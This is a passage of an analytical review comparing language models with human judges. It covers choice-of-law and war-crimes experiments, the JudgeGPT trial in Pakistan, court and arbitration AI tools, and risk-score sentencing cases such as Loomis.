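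Judges imposed the cap about as often when the designated law required it (9 of 28 cases) as when it did not (10 of 33). Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap unjust because it would leave a disfigured woman with a third of her damages, though they add that the sample is too small to be sure. Two judges who refused to apply Kansas law under the Wyoming rule did explain that they were relying on a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

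### Why a departure from the standard may be lawful

Posner and Saran admit that the experiment has a design flaw. Wyoming had a rule and South Dakota a standard, but the two also favoured different laws, Wyoming's that of the place of the accident and South Dakota's that of the friends' home state. A judge who always applied the law of the accident scene would have scored 100 per cent in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, for reasons unrelated to the difference between rules and standards. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the home state, so it scored 100 per cent under the standard, zero under the rule and 50 per cent overall.

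A more basic problem is that the South Dakota standard may not have a single right answer. Under the standard, which comes from an influential summary of American law called the Restatement, courts consider where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, a shared home state is "likely" to have the strongest connection, and in both South Dakota decisions in the file the court applied the law of that state. Klerman and Spamann thought these decisions had made the standard close to a rule. Posner and Saran disagree, because the materials allow other considerations, including which state has the better law. On their reading, a judge who chose the law of the state where the accident happened may have been exercising the judgement that the standard calls for.

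They quote one judge who did so, who thought the shared home in Nebraska trivial compared with the links to Kansas, where the driver had rented the car, the accident had happened and Parker had received treatment. The argument is reasonable, but the judge also suggested in the ruling that the driver might have been in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, although the file said he had lived there all his life.

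Many of the other departures were plainly mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designated answer under the standard, 14 said that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away after the crash, but the legal test is where people lived at the time. If the other 12 departures were lawful choices, the judges' overall score would rise from 52 to 72 per cent. GPT-5 would still lead, but by much less, and part of its lead would come from reading the file more carefully.

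Posner and Saran also ran the file through seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the designated answer in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90, o4-mini in 79, Llama 4 Maverick in 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50. None of the seven favoured the sympathetic party, but GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. GPT-4o departed from the designated answer 21 times, always in cases where the friends had lived in Kansas and the standard therefore pointed to the cap. In seven of those cases, its written reasons included the fact that Nebraska had no cap, which none of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned.

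The 200 runs are weaker evidence than decisions from 200 judges would be, because running one model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question many times. The runs also concern a single dispute. Posner and Saran did check some other possible explanations. GPT-5 could not identify the experiment that the file came from, and it still scored 100 per cent when they told it that it was taking part in an experiment.

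### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026) had already compared GPT-4o with judges on a less ordinary case. *Judge AI* repeated an experiment that Spamann and Lars Klöhn had carried out with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 law students. The defendant was a military commander convicted of helping an army that attacked civilians. On appeal, he argued that his help was a crime only if he had specifically directed it towards the attacks.

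Some participants received an earlier decision that such direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The rest received one that required it, which supported reversal. Neither precedent was strictly binding, though judges usually have good reason to follow them. Participants also read about either a remorseful commander who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who had mocked the tribunal.

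GPT-4o and the judges differed most when precedent supported upholding the remorseful commander's conviction. GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, as did about 91 per cent of the students, but only about 40 per cent of the judges. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. The figure for judges is rough because only about eight saw each version of the case. Oddly, the judges upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when precedent supported reversing it than when precedent supported upholding it.

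Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions in this experiment but not in the car crash experiment. Together, the two experiments are weak evidence that judges regularly soften the law for people who deserve it, but better evidence that legal authority constrains judges less than it constrains most of the models.

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it, since nobody thinks students would make better judges than professionals. They assume that judges departed from precedent because of something they learned on the bench. Some may have, but three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite decision, which looks more like haste. A commander's conduct after a war also has little bearing on whether he helped commit crimes during it, although Posner and Saran accept that remorse might be evidence of what he intended.

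Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges, its opinions mentioned the commander's peace work but treated it as irrelevant. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case. They also gave it a well-known essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that Fuller's judges would also disagree about the commander. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

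Sympathy affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards human judging, but they also report that GPT-4o became more likely to endorse the conviction of the remorseful man, the reverse of what the judges did.

In 12 of 14 further tests, mostly on newer models, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not always close. The rate at which Gemini 3 Pro upheld convictions differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60. Sympathy did have an effect in a few tests, including both of those on Llama 4 Scout. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the details were also in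 the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Following law or justice without balancing them

A judge who uses equity has to weigh a rule against the injustice of applying it. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on this, with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People took account of both law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasons, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules.

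Here is an invented example of the difference. A contract bars any complaint about faulty goods made more than 30 days after delivery. One buyer complains on day 31 because of a death in the family, and another complains on day 90 for no good reason. Of 100 people told to follow the law, perhaps 40 would allow the first complaint and 5 the second. Of 100 told to do justice, perhaps 85 would allow the first and 30 the second, because people would still give the deadline some weight. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would reject both complaints under the first instruction. Under the second, it might ignore the deadline and allow both because the goods were faulty.

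If a model behaves like this, the person who writes the instruction makes the most important choice in the case. Two judges with the same file could get opposite drafts because one asked for the legally correct result and the other for a fair one. Coan and Surden found the same dependence on the instruction when they changed the method of constitutional interpretation in their prompts.

A model that follows the law could still rule for Rosa, because New York law includes an exception for late tenants, with three conditions that a formalist can check one by one. The finding is more troubling where the law requires a judge to do what is fair without listing conditions, or where the judge would have to read a rule generously to avoid an unjust result.

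Katz and Zamir also tried several ways of making the models less formalistic. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although it did affect people. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic, but still far more so than people. Posner and Saran had little success with the same two prompts in the war-crimes case, so the effect probably depends on the case or the model.

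The results on precedent also seem to conflict. Switching the precedent in the war-crimes case changed how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction by about 22 percentage points. But the precedent there settled what the law was, whereas another decision applying an already clear rule may add nothing.

A model's strictness could affect a dispute before it reaches court. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes experiments in which one party to a contract faces real hardship. People in the other party's position sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right. If Rosa's landlord asked such a model whether to accept the late notice, it would probably advise him to enforce the deadline.

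### Measuring models against the judges' average

Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. Gazal (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, reports the same for criminal sentencing. Sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied much less than those from 123 retired judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with no examples, with a few examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

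The researchers also conclude that models can be more accurate than judges. This is harder to establish because nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average sentence as a stand-in. Every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers call this a conservative test and infer that the models would also be closer than the judges to any plausible correct sentence.

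That inference can fail. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average sentence is 8 years, and the judges differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always imposes 9.5 years differs from it by only 1.5, so it counts as more accurate. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the judges are off by an average of 2.8 years and the model by 3.5. The model scores better on the test but gives worse sentences because it is consistently too harsh. The inference would be safe if the models' sentences almost exactly matched the judges' average.

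The average sentence has some merit as a benchmark, because taking the mean of 123 sentences cancels out individual judges' quirks, and a sentence near the middle is at least one that many judges would accept. But averaging does not cancel out errors that the judges share. If a generation of judges punished rape too lightly, the average would be too low, and a model would score well by repeating their mistake.

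Low variation also means something different for a model than for judges, because the judges' sentences vary with the 123 people deciding them, while repeated runs of one model vary mostly by chance. This difference may not matter for Frankel's purposes, since if every court adopted the same model's sentence, the outcome would depend less on which judge a defendant got. But if courts chose different models or wrote different prompts, some of the disparity would return.

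Consistency is useful only if a tool responds when the facts change. A tool that gave 8 years for every rape would be perfectly consistent. Two cases are too few to show whether a model gives the right weight to an early guilty plea or a victim's age. *AI and the Law* proposes judging such systems by their sensitivity as well as their accuracy, consistency, bias and persuasiveness. The invented cases also deprive judges of their main advantage over a tool, which is private information, because everything they know about the case is in the file.

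### Cases on which judges themselves disagree

GPT-5 earned its perfect record on a case whose designers had chosen the answer in advance. Models have been much less consistent on questions that divide experts. Posner and Saran cite a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of legal disputes. When asked the same question again in identical words, some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions, even though the researchers had set them to vary as little as possible. Those models are older than GPT-5, but the contrast suggests that a model's consistency depends a good deal on how clear the law is.

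Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied what influences a model's decisions when the law is unclear. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker models wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as judges. If the outcome of a case changes when one side has a better advocate, the change is due to the advocacy. According to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), the quality of the arguments significantly influenced leading models.

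Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge should be open to persuasion without simply siding with the best advocate. It is hard to tell whether the models meet this standard, because no one knows the right answer to a case that split an appeal court. Researchers would have to give judges the same mix of strong and weak arguments before concluding that models do worse.

A language model may apply a clear rule rigidly, but its decisions may be easily swayed when the rule is unclear. Judges have the most discretion in these unclear cases, and a model's drafts are least dependable there, even if they read as well as those in clear cases.

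### What a judge would get from a model's draft

A draft opinion from a language model could have helped judges in the car crash case. Fourteen judges made a mistake about where the driver lived, and the GPT-5 opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce addresses that point, explaining that the driver's later move made no difference. If such a draft had led all 14 to change their answers, 36 of the 48 judges applying the standard would have reached the designated answer, instead of 22. Correcting this kind of mistake doesn't reduce judges' discretion, because they have no discretion to get the facts or the relevant date wrong.

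The same opinion also shows how a draft could narrow a judge's discretion. It doesn't mention that the choice of law could cost Parker $500,000. Most of the opinions, by judges and by GPT-5, left this out, but a judge who writes an opinion has at least read the file and may have thought about the cap. A judge who starts from the draft may never consider whether the standard allows a fairer result. The draft is legally sound, so checking it for errors would not reveal the omission.

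Experiments on models alone can't show whether judges would accept such a draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list studies in which professional judges showed anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds. Both biases would give a draft more influence than its reasoning deserves. But judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected many recommendations, and judges who dislike damages caps may reject a draft that imposes one. We can't assume that a judge with GPT-5 would follow the designated law 100 per cent of the time, or at a rate halfway between the judge's own and the model's.

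Direct evidence on how people use a model's output is only starting to appear. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant for trial judges in Pakistan. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the important text, both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the time they took by about 30 per cent with no measurable loss of quality, while the summary alone made no difference to speed or quality. The students were finding passages and rating complaints, not deciding who should win, so we can learn little from this about draft judgments. The results do suggest that pointing a reader to the original text can be more useful than summarising it.

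Judges may not come under much public pressure to check drafts closely. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Even minimal review removed the difference, though only partly among Black liberals. A court could therefore satisfy most of the public by having a judge sign the draft, even if the judge had not thought about the case.

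## AI tools in working courts and arbitration

The best evidence on how judges use a language model in ordinary work comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues ran their trial of an AI assistant with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had almost 1.9 million pending cases in 2024.

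### The JudgeGPT trial

The researchers and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy built the assistant, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and sends the ten best-matching passages to the model along with the question. Footnotes in the answer link to those passages so the judge can check them.

Judges volunteered for the trial, and about half of the country's trial judges took part. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups.

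| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Targeted training in using JudgeGPT for judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. Forty weeks after getting access, they had logged in nearly 60 times on average, compared with about 20 times for judges who had the tool but took the general course. Some of this difference arose because the targeted course set homework that required AI, but the gap kept widening long after the lectures ended.

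Many judges in the control group also used AI, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges had found for themselves. In a later survey, 55 per cent of the control group said they used some AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Detection software also classified about 15 per cent of the text in their opinions as AI-generated.

### More cases resolved

Pakistan's court statistics cover whole districts, so the researchers could not count the cases resolved by each of the three groups. Instead, they compared districts by the share of judges who had taken the targeted course in spring 2024, which was about 20 per cent in the median district. They estimate that training this share of judges led a district to resolve 1,848 more cases in 2024, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's yearly total.

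This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the randomised groups would be. Districts with many volunteers may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected how fast they worked, although the researchers found no significant differences in caseload or court size beforehand. The control group did not start its course until February 2025, after the period covered by the court figures. The national total of resolved cases also rose sharply, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. The method removes changes that all districts share, but not changes that happened to be larger in districts with more trained judges.

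The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 per cent, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases, unless their colleagues sped up too. Yet trained judges logged in to JudgeGPT about three times every two weeks and did not report working longer hours. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot be right for a share. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3 per cent figure needs checking against records for individual judges. The paper's estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saved about $38.50 depends on the same result, so it needs checking too.

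### Appeals and the quality of opinions

Faster decisions could be worse, so the researchers also looked at appeals. At the same level of exposure, appeals fell by less than 1 per cent from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The evidence for a fall is statistically weak, but there is no sign of an increase. It will take years to find out how many of these decisions higher courts overturn.

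The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the training. They used a language model to compare each judge's earlier and later opinions on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning, with no indication of which came first. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for the control group.

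A model might rate prose that resembles its own more highly, and the trained judges' opinions did contain more text classified as AI-generated. The researchers partly addressed this concern by asking two Pakistani lawyers to judge a sample of the same pairs. The lawyers' choices matched the model's 71 per cent of the time and each other's 73 per cent of the time. The result is still tentative, because the comparison covered only 259 judges and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The judges also submitted the opinions as coursework, so they may have chosen their better ones.

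The researchers found no detectable change in the length or readability of opinions. They estimated that references to statutes and precedents fell by about three per opinion, from an average of about seven. That would be a serious loss, but the estimate is so imprecise that references could actually have increased.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The table uses chat logs from 805 judges to show which tasks they gave to AI. Each figure is a task's share of a judge's conversations, averaged across the judges.

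| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| General questions about the law | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Advising how to decide a particular case | 8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4% |
| Translation, criticism of reasoning, personal use and other tasks | 5% |

One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end. Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Such requests made up only about 1 per cent of conversations for the median judge, so a minority of judges must have made them much more often than the 8 per cent average.

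The researchers also classified conversations by how much of their role judges handed to the model. In 18 per cent, judges delegated something substantial, such as choosing the outcome, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. In another 17 per cent, the judge had already made the decision and wanted help putting it into words. Judges hand over discretion only in the first kind of request. The researchers cannot tell from the logs how often judges followed the advice, and a judge may ask for a second opinion after reaching a firm view.

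Compared with the general course, targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more to improve and summarise text and to ask it fewer general legal questions. The lecturers had warned them that a model is especially likely to invent answers to such questions, which are also harder to check. The change probably made the tool safer to use, but it mostly addressed the risk of legal error. A judge who gets the law right could still rely on the model to choose between two lawful outcomes.

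### Signs of lost discretion that the trial did not measure

If JudgeGPT made judges less responsive to the particular case, sentences for the same offence might become more alike even when the facts differed. Judges might also excuse fewer late filings, or details such as an illness might stop affecting the result. Mehmood and colleagues measured none of these outcomes. They found no clear change in how opinions discussed women and religion, which is evidence about equal treatment but doesn't show whether judges still make exceptions.

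The number of appeals cannot fill this gap either. Suppose judges used to excuse 60 of every 100 late filings and now excuse only 20, and one in ten losing parties appeals. Every ruling has a losing party, so there would be 10 appeals in both periods. The total would not show that most appeals used to come from the late filers' opponents and now come from the late filers.

The quality scores have a similar limit. A judgment can set out the facts clearly and reason soundly from the rule without considering whether the rule should give way. For example, the GPT-5 opinion in the car crash experiment never mentioned how much its choice of law could cost the injured woman.

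The trial shows that keeping a human judge need not cause delay, if its estimate of resolved cases is even roughly right. It is still unknown whether judges took as much account of unusual facts in the extra decisions as in their earlier ones.

### Federal judges in the United States

American federal judges have mostly had to work out their own approach to AI, whereas Pakistan's judiciary gave its judges a tool and taught them to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active American federal judges. The response rate was 22.3 per cent (112 judges).

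More than 60 per cent of the judges who responded to the survey had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. They used AI features in legal research services such as Westlaw more than general chatbots. The legal news site LawNext reports a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the survey as a whole, which does not account for the possibility that judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply. In the extreme case where none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used AI, the share who had used it would be about 14 per cent.

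| Task | Judges who reported using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting such documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two judges out of 110. The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so these judges may have meant anything from scheduling a hearing to deciding who should win. Some answers were also inconsistent, as fifteen judges who had reported using particular AI tools later ticked "I don't use AI in my work".

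These figures suggest that few federal judges were using AI to write or decide anything at the end of 2025. But research can shape a decision before any drafting begins. If a search tool returns five cases in which courts refused an exception and misses the two in which they allowed it, the judge may never learn that the exception is available.

Judges may also receive work that their staff prepared with AI. About 40 per cent of judges said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and several did not know how their staff used it. A quarter had no official policy on its use. One judge's law clerk had asked an AI tool for a memo out of curiosity and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. A clerk can catch fake citations by looking up the cases, but it is much harder to notice that a memo has left out a fact that might have justified a different result.

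### Draft rulings in California

Two of California's largest courts are testing an AI tool from a company called Learned Hand, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Los Angeles County, six judges and their research attorneys use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a judge may share with the parties before the hearing so that they can argue about it. In Riverside County, seven court attorneys have access to the tool, and the court says they do not use it for tentative rulings.

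The judge still makes the decision in both courts, but the parties may not know that the tool played any part. Each court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. On a literal reading, a judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI's ten-page draft would not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether people knew their cases were used for testing. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the court was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, but the contract also allows tests on live cases.

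The contract also covers some criminal matters, including motions to exclude evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. One judge recalled colleagues suggesting at a lunch that the tool might one day draft tentative decisions on claims of racial bias under the state's Racial Justice Act. The court's chief executive denied any plan to do this, but a spokesperson later confirmed that the contract would permit it. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis", an effect known as anchoring.

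Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, raised the same worry in KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). He pointed out that a human clerk's draft can also reach a judge who has not yet analysed the case. It is therefore fair to compare the tool's draft with a clerk's. A clerk may be just as likely to miss an unusual fact, but different clerks will miss different ones. If every courtroom uses the same tool, any tendency it has to overlook hardship or favour strict deadlines will appear in all of them.

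The Los Angeles court says it holds the tool to the standards it expects of its clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those are sensible standards for a draft, but they don't measure how the draft affects the judge's ruling. The court could measure that by giving judges the draft in a random half of suitable cases and comparing their rulings with those in the other half. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published results when CalMatters reported on the trial of the tool in May 2026.

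### Similar cases in China

Some Chinese systems help to draft judgments and also show judges how other courts have decided similar cases, which may be harder to disregard than a draft. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe one of these, the Same Type Case Reference system, in *JudgeGPT*, an article that shares its name with the Pakistani tool. The system's software finds and analyses comparable cases and helps to produce draft judgments. The article links China's enthusiasm for such systems partly to its large caseload and partly to a wish to standardise decisions.

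Searching for sentences in similar cases addresses Frankel's complaint that the result depends too much on the judge. It can also expose unexplained severity, since a defendant facing three years can ask why others got one. But it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Suppose a man injures someone in a fight after the victim threatened his child. A search that matches cases by weapon and injury might return 40 sentences averaging 12 months. A search that also looks for provocation might return only five, averaging six months. Both averages are accurate, but the search's designer has decided whether the threat counts.

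How far such a system limits discretion also depends on what a judge must do to depart from it. If judges can ignore the comparison without explanation, they can treat it like any other research. If they must justify each departure to a superior, it becomes easier to follow the average. Virginia's judges similarly had to give reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines but not for following them. A duty to explain can still be valuable, because it makes the judge identify what is different about the case.

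Claims about the benefits of court AI systems often come from the organisations that build or run them. For example, Ferrari and colleagues repeat a report that some of these systems can cut processing time by more than half, but the source is a case study by IBM, which sells AI systems. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether the systems changed who won.

### Draft awards in arbitration

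Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, now offers an "AI arbitrator" that drafts the decision, known as an award. The service opened on 3 November 2025, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), and started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

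The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains how the service works. Both parties must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence, then check that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. None of these steps requires the arbitrator to explain changes to the draft, though the association also has separate rules for AI-led arbitration.

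Letting the parties check the summary helps protect those with unusual cases. If a builder missed a deadline because the site had flooded and the summary leaves out the flood, the builder can point that out before the AI starts drafting. But the check does not cover the drafting itself. The AI could record the flood correctly and still give it no weight, and only the human arbitrator could then correct that.

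Limiting the tool to documents-only disputes also removes some of the usual objections to it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this limit excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is credible. The arbitrator and the AI work from the same file, so the arbitrator has little information that the AI lacks. Two companies can also consent to the tool, and may reasonably prefer a quick and predictable answer to a more individual one, but they could not make that choice for a tenant or a defendant in court.

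*The AI Arbitrator*, another law firm overview, from Troutman, explains that the association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The drafts may therefore repeat earlier arbitrators' habits, including any reluctance to excuse late notice. Human arbitrators remain responsible for the award and can depart from those habits, but they must notice a reason to do so while reviewing a complete draft.

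The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35 per cent and time savings of 20 to 25 per cent in a fact sheet dated 8 October 2025. The service opened almost four weeks later, so the figures cannot come from paying customers' cases after the launch. The fact sheet omits how often arbitrators change the draft, which would be more useful to know because arbitrators would save the most time by approving every draft unread.

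## Court rulings and rules that leave the decision to the judge

Courts that allow decision-support tools usually require a person to make the final decision, as the American Arbitration Association does for its awards. The leading American case on what this means for a judge is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which a trial judge had cited a COMPAS risk score when ruling out probation.

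### What the court decided in Loomis

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that the scores should not be used to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

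Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He first claimed that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the score because its formula was secret. The court replied that he had seen everything the judge saw. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 arrests, so he could correct any mistakes and argue that the scores were wrong.

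He also claimed that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court accepted that this could be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought a score considered alongside other factors gave the judge more complete information.

The third claim concerned sex. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it compared each offender with others of the same sex. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not settle the point. The court held that accounting for sex made the forecasts more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex. He had not claimed a breach of the separate constitutional right to equal protection, so the court did not rule on that.

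The court upheld the sentence but set limits for future cases. A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may help the judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and inform the judge that:

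- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating;
- its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

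Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She also criticised her own court for refusing to let the maker of COMPAS file a brief when "the court needed all the help it could get." The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers.

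### Whether an appeal court can tell that a score was decisive

The uses the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed overlap with those it banned. For many offenders, deciding whether they can live safely in the community is the same as deciding whether to imprison them. Loomis's judge mentioned the score while ruling out probation, and the court accepted this because the judge had other reasons.

However, those reasons were not fully independent of the score. One was Loomis's record under supervision, and the COMPAS report included five or more returns to custody while on parole and four new charges or arrests while on probation. A judge who cites a bad record and then a high score calculated largely from it may count the same facts twice.

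The Supreme Court also relied on the trial judge's later statement, at a hearing on Loomis's challenge, that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. That may be true, but a judge can be honestly mistaken about this, because people don't always notice when a number has anchored their thinking.

Suppose two judges read the same file. Judge A already intends to impose prison before seeing the offender's risk score, while Judge B leans towards probation until he sees that the score is high. Both send the offender to prison and explain that the crime was serious, the record was bad and the score was high. Because the transcripts are identical, an appeal court would uphold both sentences, even though the score changed only Judge B's.

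An appeal court can ask whether the other factors could support the sentence, but that would show only that prison was a lawful choice. Probation might have been lawful too, and the court still wouldn't know why Judge B rejected it.

The limits in *Loomis* have some value because they would catch a judge who gave no reason except the score, or who felt bound to follow it. The case was a poor test of a score's influence, because Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But an appeal court usually sees one case, and the bail studies could detect the influence of advice only by comparing thousands.

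The required warnings are also hard to apply. A judge who learns that a tool may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know by how much, and could discount the score heavily or not at all. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not received these warnings, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without sending the case back for the judge to consider them.

### Later American cases

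The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. Lu (2025), in *Predicting Future Criminals*, writes that there is still fairly little precedent on the constitutional limits of these tools, and that *Loomis* is its foundation. The Indiana Supreme Court had similarly held in 2010 that a score may help a judge decide how an offender serves a sentence, but not how long the sentence is.

Iowa's courts have mostly avoided the constitutional question. In one case, Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his former girlfriend's door, and the prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence. His presentence report contained one sentence about a risk tool, which indicated that he needed intensive supervision. The judge mentioned this result when rejecting the plea agreement and sent him to prison for up to ten years.

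An Iowa appeal court overturned Montez Guise's sentence because it found no legislation that authorised judges to use the risk assessment tool. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court restored the sentence without deciding whether the judge should have used the tool, because Guise had not objected at the sentencing hearing. Justice Brent Appel agreed, but warned that Iowa law does not allow "mere conclusions to be mounted on spikes" and paraded around courtrooms without statistical context. According to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018), the court disposed of three such challenges that week in the same way.

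Demetrias Martin was serving 25 years for robbery, and a judge had to decide whether he must serve at least 50 or 70 per cent of his sentence, a difference of five years. State law required the judge to consider a "validated risk assessment". The assessment rated Martin a high risk for violent reoffending but did not explain why, and his lawyer objected that he could not challenge a bare conclusion. The judge said the assessment could carry only minimal weight because its factors were unknown, and chose 70 per cent mainly because of the harm to the victim and the community.

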